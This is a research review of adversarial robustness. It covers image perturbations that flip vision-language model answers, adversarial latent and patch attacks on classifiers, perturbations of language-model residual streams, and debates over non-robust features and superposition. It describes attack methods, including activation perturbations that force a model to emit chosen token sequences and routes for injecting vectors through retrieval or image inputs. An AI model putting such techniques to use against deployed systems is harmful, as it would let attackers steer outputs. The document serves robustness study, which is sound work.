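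Altering an image can also correct a wrong answer. In one run, the shifts, crops, rescalings and rotations produced 73,353 altered copies. On these, 2,136 correct answers became wrong and 1,809 wrong answers became correct, so accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Comparing only accuracy before and after would miss nearly all of these changes.

A rotation or shift can change the correct answer to a question such as which object is on the left. To check whether this explained the flipped answers, Wani and colleagues took 100 images from another dataset and applied changes that leave every object in place. Blur flipped 8.0% of answers, JPEG compression 7.4% and random noise 2.9%, while changes in brightness and contrast flipped at most 1.8%.

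The paper's results for random noise are hard to reconcile. In a separate experiment on 400 SEED-Bench images, noise with a strength of 1/255 to 16/255 flipped about 50% of answers, compared with the 2.9% above. The datasets differ, but the paper doesn't explain the gap, and 50% would be far more than rotating the whole picture causes. I would not rely on the 50% figure until someone repeats the experiment. Less surprisingly, projected gradient descent attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 changed about 95% of answers, whether they altered coarse patterns, fine detail or both.

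Larger models were not more stable. Accuracy rose from 61.7% for Qwen3-VL-2B to 65.4% for the 4B model, but the share of images with at least one flip also rose, from 37.6% to 47.6%. From Gemma 3 4B to 12B, that share rose from 47.1% to 67.1%. The smallest LLaVA model had the lowest share, 19.9%, but answered only 33% of questions correctly. A low flip rate alone does not make a model good, since a model that always chose option A would never flip.

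Wani and colleagues then compared the models' final-layer hidden activations for the original and altered images, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Just before Qwen3-VL-2B began its answer, the similarity averaged 0.99 for sideways shifts and 0.87 for text such as "Answer is B".

To judge the size of such movement, they compared it with the typical distance between the activations of two unrelated images. Shifts moved the activation by 4% of that distance, rotations by 9% and the text by 78%. The 78% comes from activations averaged over a freely worded answer, so a change of wording could account for part of it. It also combines flipped and unflipped answers, but if the 19% that flipped had moved by the full distance, the others would still have moved by about 72% of it on average. In the two Gemma models, the same text moved the activation by only about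 a fifth of the distance between unrelated images, so the largest movement may be specific to one small model.

The margin, the gap in log-probability between the chosen option and the next most probable one, is a more direct warning sign. At a margin of 2, the chosen option is 7.4 times as probable as the next, and at 0.1 it is only 1.1 times as probable, though the answer is the same. In the examples that Wani and colleagues plot, noise steadily shrank the margin before any answer changed.

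A test that records only answers may pass a model that is one small change away from an error. Movement in the activations is weaker evidence of danger, because a model that can report that a picture is tilted has to represent the tilt somewhere, and this does no harm if its answers to other questions don't depend on it.

### Changing the factors behind an image

An experimenter can also search over a generator's latent vector $z$ instead of over pixels. If the generator $g$ and the classifier are both differentiable, the chain rule shows which way to move $z$:

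$$\nabla_z L = J_g(z)^\top\, \nabla_x L$$

The matrix $J_g(z)$ lists how fast each pixel value changes with each latent number. The attack therefore works as before, except that each step passes through the generator and tends to produce a coherent change, such as a darker sky, instead of faint grain.

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) extended this to the generator's inner layers in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*. They used BigGAN, which generates photograph-like images, and perturbed the activations at each stage as it generated an image. These are hidden activations of the generator, but they act as generative factors for the images the classifier receives. Early layers control shape and layout, and late layers control texture and edges.

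For each image, the researchers picked a wrong label at random, then gradually raised the limit on the perturbation's L2 norm until the classifier predicted that label. They measured each activation's change in units of its usual standard deviation. The table shows the average norm at which the label changed.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
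| EfficientNet-B4, standard training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training (L2) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training (L-infinity) | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

A change with a norm of 4.2, spread evenly over a million activations, shifts each by only 0.0042 standard deviations. When the search could change all layers, it succeeded on over 80% of images for every classifier.

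Adversarial training on pixel changes made ResNet50 much harder to fool through the last six layers, but easier to fool through the first six. Dunn and colleagues suggest that this training discourages the network from relying on texture, so it depends more on coarse features, which can also mislead it.

The norms are not the smallest possible ones. A search over all layers has the option of changing only the middle six, so it should never need a larger perturbation than a search limited to those six, but for three of the four classifiers it did. The large differences between rows are probably real, but small ones may reflect how well the search worked.

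Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, also altered BigGAN's inner activations, but to produce visible features that a person could describe. In their most successful version, the generator draws a patch covering a sixteenth of a photograph. They optimised each patch over many photographs, positions and distortions so that it would push almost any image towards a chosen wrong label.

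One patch that made a ResNet50 misclassify bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that a traffic light might have the same effect. Pasting a photograph of one beside a bee changed the network's prediction from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%. The best 10 of 100 patches were also printed and photographed next to each of nine objects. The network's confidence in the chosen wrong label averaged 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the printed patches worked well in some photographs and hardly at all in others.

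Both of these studies changed many latent numbers at once. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) introduced Detect, a testing tool that changes one at a time. Its generator, StyleGAN2, has 9,088 internal channels, many of which control a recognisable attribute such as eyebrow shape or lighting. Detect uses gradients to pick the channels that most affect the classifier's score, moves each by a fixed step and records whether the score falls by more than 40%. A vision-language model then judges whether the changed attribute is relevant to the task.

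Chen and colleagues compared two networks that detect eyeglasses in portraits, both with over 99% test accuracy. For a ResNet50, irrelevant attributes caused 86 of the 415 large drops in the score that they analysed (21%). For SWAG ViT, a transformer whose main layers they kept frozen during training, irrelevant attributes caused 113 of 168 (67%). These counts exclude channels that mattered for only one image, which removes about two thirds of SWAG ViT's drops but only a quarter of ResNet50's. A 40% drop in the score does not necessarily change the label, so the counts measure sensitivity rather than errors.

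In a second stage, Detect adjusts the step until the label is about to change. Altering one channel was often enough. On eyeglasses, this changed the image about a third as much as Mimicry, an earlier tool that alters the whole latent vector.

### Errors on and off the data manifold

The data manifold is the small part of pixel space that realistic images occupy. A perturbation can move an image along the manifold, to another realistic image, or off it, to an image that no camera would produce.

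Suppose all real data lie on a horizontal line, at points $(x_1, 0)$, and the correct label is "positive" when $x_1$ is above zero. A classifier that predicts "positive" when $x_1 + 100x_2$ is above zero is right everywhere on the line. Starting from $(1, 0)$, a change along the line must cover a distance of 1 to flip the prediction, and the correct label flips too. A change of just over 0.01 straight down also flips the prediction, although $x_1$ stays the same. Training can't correct the weight of 100 because $x_2$ is zero in every example.

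Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared adversarial examples on and off the manifold of realistic images. They used synthetic images with a known manifold, and digits, clothing and faces with a learned approximation. They found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. Those on the manifold behave like ordinary test errors, and training on them improves accuracy on new images. A network can therefore be accurate on realistic images and still fail just off the manifold, and the two kinds of weakness may need different remedies.

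The latent bound of Fawzi and colleagues concerns changes along the manifold, and the generator experiments above fit that category only loosely. Altering an inner activation may produce a value that no latent vector $z$ would, so the image can lie outside the generator's normal range. A photograph with a pasted patch is also not a typical photograph.

### Whether the correct answer stays the same

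A small change in latent space can change the image a lot. For example, if one latent number sets the brightness of a whole picture with 150,528 colour values, raising it by 0.1 changes the image by about 39 in L2 norm. Detect's label-changing images differ from the originals by about 0.07 to 0.12 per colour value (root mean square), at least eleven times the average change that Szegedy and colleagues needed for AlexNet. People can see such changes, so it matters most whether the original label is still correct.

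Dunn and colleagues asked five people to vote on each picture. They discarded the originals that the majority did not recognise, which were over a quarter of those shown, and counted an attack as successful only if the majority still gave the altered picture its original class. This is the most direct check in these studies, but the judges saw the original beside the altered copy, which may have made them more willing to accept a doubtful picture.

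Casper and colleagues altered only a limited area of each photograph, leaving most of it unchanged. To check that a patch did not simply depict the target class, they ran the attacked network on the patch alone and kept the patch only if the network did not assign it the target label. This check is weak because it relies on a network that misclassifies patches. More convincingly, when they pasted in real pictures of the target class instead, the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.0024, so depicting the target is not enough to explain why the patches work.

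Detect uses a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, to classify attributes as relevant or irrelevant and to relabel images near the boundary. Chen and colleagues compared several such models with human annotators, using 1,069 answers from 69 people. Agreement was high for relabelling but lower for relevance, which is the judgement that separates harmless responses from suspicious ones. Wani and colleagues flipped the answers of models from the same family as Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking by shifting or rotating a picture, so some of Detect's labels may also depend on small details of the image.

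## Experiments that change the hidden activations of language models

Altering a hidden activation tests only the layers after it, not the whole network as altering an image does. Most researchers who alter activations use language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

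The experimenter swaps in an altered vector at some layer and compares the result with an ordinary run on the same prompt. Some researchers measure the effect as the L2 distance between the late-layer vectors of the two runs. Others use the KL divergence between the original next-token probabilities $P$ and the new ones $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

This is zero when the two runs assign the same probabilities, and large when the altered run assigns a low probability to tokens that were probable in the original run. Neither measure directly shows whether the most probable token has changed.

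### Stable regions with sharp borders

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation gradually from one prompt to another. Let $A$ and $B$ be the vectors after the first layer at the last token of two prompts, and let $F(X)$ be the vector after the last layer when $X$ replaces $A$. They measured

$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\|_2$$

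for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". The top predictions are "quiet" and "a". As $\alpha$ rose, the output of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions, and other researchers call them activation plateaus.

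They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In models with random weights, the distance grew almost linearly. In trained models, it rose in a step, which was steeper in larger models. Either the trained models have more regions or their regions have sharper borders. Two-dimensional slices through the activation space of OLMo-7B show the borders sharpening during training, and a few seem to show one region splitting into two.

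These curves don't rise immediately, which is evidence that not every activation is sensitive to small changes. Training concentrates the sensitivity at the borders rather than removing it, and a small step there has a larger effect in a big trained model than in a small or untrained one.

Janiak and colleagues also compared stable regions with the much smaller regions in which a network is exactly or nearly linear. To estimate roughly how many linear regions an interpolation crossed, they counted the gates in Qwen2-0.5B's last layer that had switched sign by the end of it. Gates are units that pass or block a signal depending on their sign. Hundreds or thousands had switched, although the output usually jumped only once. An image and its adversarial copy lie in different linear regions, but by this estimate a model can cross many of these borders with little effect on its output.

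The claim that stable regions follow the meaning of a prompt has weaker support. In the large sample, the pairs with the steepest curves ended in different tokens, and the pairs with the gentlest curves ended in the same token, including some unrelated passages that both ended in "the". After a single layer, the vector at the last position probably still reflects mostly that token, so the regions may follow the last token rather than the meaning. Each curve was also divided by its own end value, so a straight curve doesn't show that the total change was small. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

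### How flat a plateau is

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that the L2 distance rises steadily before the jump in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a slope that varies from case to case. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, shrank one token's vector by between 0.05% and 5% in three models. The downstream change was roughly proportional to the size of the perturbation. His prompts were random tokens, and ordinary text might behave differently. In both studies, a "stable" region still responds to perturbations, but only slightly.

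A plot of KL divergence can make a plateau look flatter than it is. Giglemiani and colleagues got a step-shaped curve even when they perturbed the vector just before the model computes its final scores, where no later layer could have corrected the change. This is probably because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. If two tokens are equally likely, raising the score of one by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.00125, but raising it by 1 gives 0.12, 96 times as much.

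They also found that the L2 distance rose fastest after more than a small change. On average, this was 52% of the way towards another prompt's activation, and 65% of the way towards a random point drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

Plateaus were less pronounced when the starting point was random instead of an activation the model had produced. This resembles the behavior of the image classifiers that are accurate on realistic images but fail just off the data manifold. A model may tolerate small changes mainly around the activations it normally computes.

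### The errors of sparse autoencoders

Researchers who want to break an activation into features often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a long list of directions $d_i$ and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed vector and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for most features. Training keeps the rebuilt vector close to the original, and the remaining difference is the reconstruction error.

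In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with autoencoders' reconstructions of them. According to Giglemiani and colleagues' summary, this changed the next-token probabilities more than substituting a random vector at the same distance from the original. The result was puzzling because nobody had chosen the autoencoders' errors to do damage, yet they seemed to lie in especially harmful directions.

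Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test on about 2 million tokens and confirmed the gap, but they attributed much of it to the random vectors. Gurnee's random vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, if a layer has 768 dimensions but its activations vary along only 50 of them, a random vector of length 1 typically has a length of about 0.26 within those 50 dimensions, and the rest of the vector may hardly affect later layers.

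For a fairer comparison, Lee and Heimersheim used as noise the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. At layer 6, reconstruction errors did about as much damage as this noise at the same length, though the match varied considerably between layers. The original noise did unusually little damage, so the errors are probably not unusually harmful on the whole.

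A later paper, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the autoencoder's error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders mostly make large errors in the same contexts as smaller ones. Errors that depend so heavily on the activation may well lie along directions that activations use, which would fit Lee and Heimersheim's explanation. The autoencoder may introduce the part that a linear function can't predict.

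Lee and Heimersheim also cast doubt on the gap between 52% and 65%. A step from one activation towards any target adds some of the target and subtracts some of the original, and the subtraction also does damage. When they instead perturbed activations along the difference between two unrelated vectors, real and random vectors had almost the same effect. Testing whether a model responds differently to its own features than to noise therefore requires carefully matched controls.

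### Feature directions and their mixtures

There is a theoretical reason to expect such a difference. A network that computes with features in superposition has to suppress weak readings caused by interference while letting strong ones through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, call this feature-specific error correction. If language models do this, a perturbation along one feature should disturb the output more than an equally long perturbation split between two features, because each half is more likely to be suppressed as interference.

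They rotated an activation $a$ towards a chosen direction without changing its length. If $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to $a$, a rotation by the angle $\alpha$ gives

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\, a + \sin(\alpha)\, \|a\|\, u$$

The change removes the same amount of the original activation for every direction, which avoids the problem of unequal subtraction. The researchers made the change at layer 2 and measured the response at the second-to-last layer. For each direction, they took the median response over 30 short anchor prompts and recorded the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest angle at which the response crosses a threshold.

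Their main candidate features were contrastive directions. The direction for gender, for example, is the average difference between activations for prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 of these directions, for concepts such as wealth and tense, and for natural and programming languages. They also tested sparse autoencoder features and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for perturbations with a large effect downstream. For comparison, they used random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and average differences between randomly paired activations.

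An exponent $p$ describes how a mixture of two directions compares with each direction alone. Measure the size of a rotation by the sine of its angle. Split a mixture into its two parts, and divide each part by the size at which that direction breaks the plateau alone. Calling the results $s_1$ and $s_2$, the mixture breaks the plateau when

$$s_1^p + s_2^p = 1$$

With $p = 2$, only the combined length of the two parts matters, so the pure directions are not special. As $p$ grows, the larger part matters more, and in the limit each direction has an independent threshold.

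Suppose that two directions are equally sensitive, and that an equal mixture has to be $r$ times as large as either alone. Each part is then $r/\sqrt{2}$, so $2(r/\sqrt{2})^p = 1$, which gives

$$r = 2^{1/2 - 1/p}$$

The fitted exponent for the wealth and gender directions in Gemma-2-9B was 2.4, so $r$ is 1.06. An equal mixture must therefore be pushed about 6% further than either direction alone to break the plateau. If each direction alone broke it at 30 degrees, the mixture would break it at about 32. The last column of the table applies the formula for $r$ to the mean exponents for Gemma-2-9B.

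| Directions | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 3.3% |
| Differences of random pairs | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.5% |

The effect is small, and for MELBO the interval almost reaches 2. The evidence for contrastive directions is stronger. Their mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models from different families, several layers and three measures of response. When the researchers gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. The differences between random pairs are the best control, because they vary as real activations do and lack only a shared concept.

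A model can favour more features than it has dimensions only if the exponent $p$ exceeds 2. With $p = 2$, the response depends on a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent special directions as the layer has dimensions. The true exponent may be higher than the measured one because contrastive directions probably only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on these exact values because the toy network differs so much from a language model.

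They also consider two other possible explanations for the plateaus: a general robustness that models learn, or a mechanism that moves activations back to the manifold they normally occupy. A high exponent $p$ is not enough to identify a feature, because in preliminary tests, searching for directions with the highest $p$ turned up some that did not otherwise behave like features. Gemma-2-9B shows clear plateaus here, although Janiak and colleagues had named the Gemma family as an exception, and neither paper explains the discrepancy.

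A perturbation's effect depends far more on its direction than on whether it is pure or mixed. Measured by KL divergence, perturbations along the most responsive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of those along the least responsive ones. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so the underlying difference could be closer to eightfold.

The published examples used large rotations to change what Gemma-2-9B wrote, even along sensitive directions. A 30-degree turn towards the poverty end of the wealth direction made the model continue a neutral sentence by describing a man too poor to buy food, and a 20-degree turn towards the feminine end of the gender direction made it describe a woman with earrings. These rotations move the activation by about 52% and 35% of its own length. Smaller rotations might also have worked, since the examples were meant to show that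 the directions carry meaning.

### Directions chosen to control the output

All these directions came from data, from chance or from a search for a large effect of any kind. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, instead used gradients to find perturbations that make a model produce an exact sequence of tokens. He altered the vectors of the first $a$ tokens, just after the model had turned the tokens into vectors, and picked the target sequences at random. The longest sequence he could force half of the time was roughly proportional to the number of vectors he controlled:

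$$t_{\max} = \kappa\, a$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one vector can dictate.

| Model | Numbers in one vector ($d$) | Output tokens that one vector controls ($\kappa$) | Numbers needed per output token ($d/\kappa$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 28 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
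| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26 |

Altering a single vector in Pythia-1.4B can make the model output well over a hundred tokens of chosen nonsense, word for word. In Pythia-70M, this control didn't weaken when up to 100 unrelated tokens separated the altered vector from the output, and after 2,000 tokens one vector still determined about eight output tokens.

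Fort explains this by counting dimensions. If each controlled number has a fixed amount of influence, $\kappa$ should grow in proportion to $d$. The table supports this only loosely. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B but a smaller $\kappa$, and Phi-1 needs three times as many controlled numbers per output token as Pythia-410M. The models are also small by current standards.

Replacing a token gives an attacker much less control over the output than altering a vector. In Pythia-70M, Fort had to choose about eight input tokens to force a single output token, and one altered vector controlled about 200 times as many output tokens as one replaced token. But a token is a choice from about 50,000 options, or 15.6 bits, while a vector of 512 16-bit numbers holds 8,192 bits, so tokens gave more control per bit. Text input limits an attacker because it offers few choices, not because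 the model handles text more robustly.

Fort did not limit the size of his perturbations and left size-limited attacks to later research, so his results show how much control a freely chosen vector gives, but not that a tiny change is enough. For images, Sutton and colleagues compared short chosen changes with longer random ones. None of the experiments above ran a similar test for activations, which would find the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted token and compare it with random perturbations of the same length.

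A language model can still be stable and easy to control. Most small random changes leave an activation inside its plateau, and even a step towards another prompt's activation usually has to go about halfway before the output changes sharply. The plateau's border may be much closer in some other direction, which neither random noise nor a second prompt would reveal. Some activations probably also start close to a border, such as those for prompts where the model's top two options are almost tied.

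### Who could make such changes

People who use a model through a website can send it text and perhaps images, but they can't edit its residual stream. Editing it requires control of the computation, and anyone with that control could change the model's answer directly. Fort names two exceptions. Some retrieval systems look up documents in a database and insert them into the model as vectors, which gives whoever runs the database access to the activations. Many models that accept images also turn each picture into vectors and place these among the vectors for the text. But a user who supplies the picture controls only its pixels, so the attack works only if some image produces the vectors it needs. Fort also computed each perturbation for the model he attacked, so his results don't show whether one would work on another model.

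Activation experiments can still help locate where an error arises. Suppose a typing mistake changes a model's answer, and the vector after the first layer moves by 2% of the distance to the vector for an unrelated prompt. A change that small normally has little effect, so either the activation was already close to a border or the mistake pushed it in an unusually sensitive direction. If the vector moves by 60% of that distance, the first layer has turned a small change in the text into a large one, and the later layers may be responding normally.

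## Experiments on which features carry the weakness

Perturbing a trained network shows where it is weak but not why. Researchers look for the cause by changing something before or during training, such as the labels, the images or the number of dimensions in a layer, and checking whether the weakness changes too.

One explanation for the weakness is that images contain non-robust features, faint patterns that networks learn because they predict the label. If so, a network should be able to learn something about real images from adversarial perturbations alone. Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If that is the cause, a network with enough dimensions for all its features should have no adversarial examples. A perturbation might also exploit an accident of one network's weights, in which case other networks should learn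 nothing from it and it should seldom fool them.

### Learning from perturbations alone

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea of non-robust features by training a network on images that look mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.
2. Assign each training image a wrong label, and perturb the image slightly until the classifier predicts that label. A cat might become a picture that still looks like a cat but that the classifier labels "deer".
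3. Store the perturbed picture under the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, the wrong label is always the next class in the list, so every cat is labeled "deer". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then label real cats "deer" and score close to zero. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations, which had an L2 budget of 0.5, must therefore have contained something also present in images of real deer.

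In another version, the wrong labels are random, so they are unrelated to the visible shapes. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, repeated both versions and got 46.8% with random labels and 21.9% with a fixed relabelling. On ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine classes, they got 49.2% and 38.3%. The effect is clearly repeatable, but its size varies a lot.

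This would also explain why the errors transfer between models. If a faint pattern really predicts "deer", separately trained networks will tend to learn it, and adding it to a cat picture will mislead the ones that do.

The version with random labels has a weakness, because a perturbation towards "deer" may add a very faint deer shape, and the new network could learn from that visible shape instead. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. The fixed relabelling is a better test because its strong visible shapes would lead the network to the wrong answer.

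### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. He attacked a network $f$ while requiring ten other networks $f_i$, trained on the same task, to keep giving the correct answer $y$. Each step lowered the sum

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{targ}}) + \text{average of } L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $y_{\text{targ}}$ is the chosen wrong label. He then tried the examples on a freshly trained network that had played no part in the search, and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. In the table, transfer means that the fresh network gave the chosen wrong label. The last two columns describe a network trained on the relabelled pictures and tested on ordinary ones.

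| Perturbations | Transfer to a fresh network | Predicts the correct label | Predicts the next label in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same budget | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 budget 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same budget | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network at least 98.6% of the time, so they were not weaker attacks on it. But the network trained on the perturbed images learned only the visible shapes and labelled cats "deer". The perturbations match what *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls adversarial bugs.

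In a response published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such bugs exist and said they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to non-robust features. They also saw support for their account of transfer, since a new network had learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer. I find this convincing for CIFAR-10, because Nakkiran searched only for perturbations that don't transfer, not for ones that a network can't learn from.

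Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples in a task that he argues has no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or 1 and slight noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data. The weakness probably came from memorising wrong labels, which forces the network's output to change sharply between very similar images.

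He also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature, which he considers empty because every dataset has such features. In the earlier example of data on a horizontal line, $x_1 + 100x_2$ counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although $x_2$ is always zero in the data and the weakness comes entirely from the weight of 100.

The relabelling experiment can distinguish this case from a real pattern. If $(1, 0)$ is perturbed to $(1, -0.011)$ and relabelled "negative", a new classifier learns to link $x_1$ to the wrong label or to rely on $x_2$, which is always zero in real data. It could therefore do no better than chance on real points. Networks trained on relabelled photographs do better than chance on real ones, so at least some of the patterns they learn are present in real photographs.

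### Patterns that help only some kinds of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful outside training with labels. They made one version of CIFAR-10 that keeps only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier, and another that keeps only the robust features of an adversarially trained one. To make each image, they started from an unrelated one and altered it until the classifier's second-to-last layer responded as it did to the original CIFAR-10 image.

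They then trained networks on these pictures, either with labels or with one of three methods that don't need labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. To score a method, they trained a linear classifier on the resulting activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images.

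The lowest score for any method on CIFAR-10 was 0.79 with robust features and 0.31 with non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.65 when training used labels, but only 0.14 with a diffusion model. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when both networks were ResNet-50s.

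Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, useful for one way of learning and not real features of the images. The evidence supports only the claim that they are useful for one way of learning. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness by how well a feature predicts the label, and a method that trains without labels is less likely to learn a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting them. The result still limits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer, because two networks trained on the same images may learn different non-robust features if their training goals differ.

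The paper also weakens a related claim from 2019, that ordinary training on images with only robust features produces a robust network. Such a network kept at most 19% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with an L2 budget of 0.5, so removing non-robust features from the data was not enough to remove the weakness.

### Faint patterns and visible shapes

Non-robust features may be small parts of things that people recognise, even though they look like noise. Springer and colleagues suggest, for example, that a network might respond to a cat's whiskers, which predict "cat" well but can be added or erased with a small change to the image. They call such features entangled with robust ones, and contrast them with features that respond to unrelated quirks of a dataset.

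To test this, they took the networks trained on relabelled pictures, which should have learned mainly non-robust features, and tested them on images in which only the features of an adversarially trained classifier were useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have scored no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with random labels scored 21% to 23%, against 10% by chance. Part of this gain could come from the leakage that Goh described. The network trained with a fixed relabelling scored only 11% to 14%, but any visible shapes it had learned would have lowered its score. On ImageNet-9, the same control scored 22% to 24%, about twice chance, which is better evidence for entanglement.

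Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for visible shapes in the perturbations. For each of 200 photographs, they attacked 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. Averaging cancels random differences between networks and keeps what they have in common. The averaged perturbation for a photograph of a shark showed the shark's outline with its light and dark areas reversed, so adding it to the photograph reduced the shark's contrast.

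People who saw only the averaged perturbations picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% by guessing. For perturbations from a single network, the researchers used another classifier, VGG-16, which classified about 5% of them correctly and 56% of the averaged ones.

The averaged perturbations were also stronger. With a change of 0.02 per colour value, they lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, compared with 63.3% for perturbations from a single ResNet50. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline, accuracy fell to between 32% and 37%. When they kept only the part over the background, it fell to between 61% and 69%. Because they altered the perturbation directly, this is good evidence that the changes to the object cause most of the drop in accuracy.

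The average contains only what many networks share. Much of a single network's perturbation may be specific to that network, so not every perturbation is necessarily mostly a hidden picture. The shared part matters more for transfer, though, and seems to be largely changes to things people can see.

### How overlapping features cause errors

In superposition, the hidden activation is a sum of overlapping feature directions, $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $v_i$ has length 1 and $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. A later layer can measure feature $j$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$:

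$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is the interference, which disappears if all the directions are at right angles.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents cat, dog and grass. Cat has the direction $(1, 0)$ and dog has $(0, 1)$, and the network predicts whichever animal has the higher reading along its direction. An image contains cat at strength 0.5, dog at 0.6 and no grass, so the network correctly predicts "dog". If grass increases by 0.1 while the strengths of cat and dog stay the same, the effect on the prediction depends on the direction that represents grass.

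| Direction for grass | Cat reading | Dog reading | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third dimension of its own | 0.50 | 0.60 | dog |
| $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.57 | 0.53 | cat |
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.57 | 0.67 | dog |

Grass is irrelevant to the correct answer, but changing it flips the prediction in the second row. The same change has no effect in the third row, although that network also has three features in two dimensions. A perturbation that exploits interference therefore transfers only if the other network's features overlap in a similar way.

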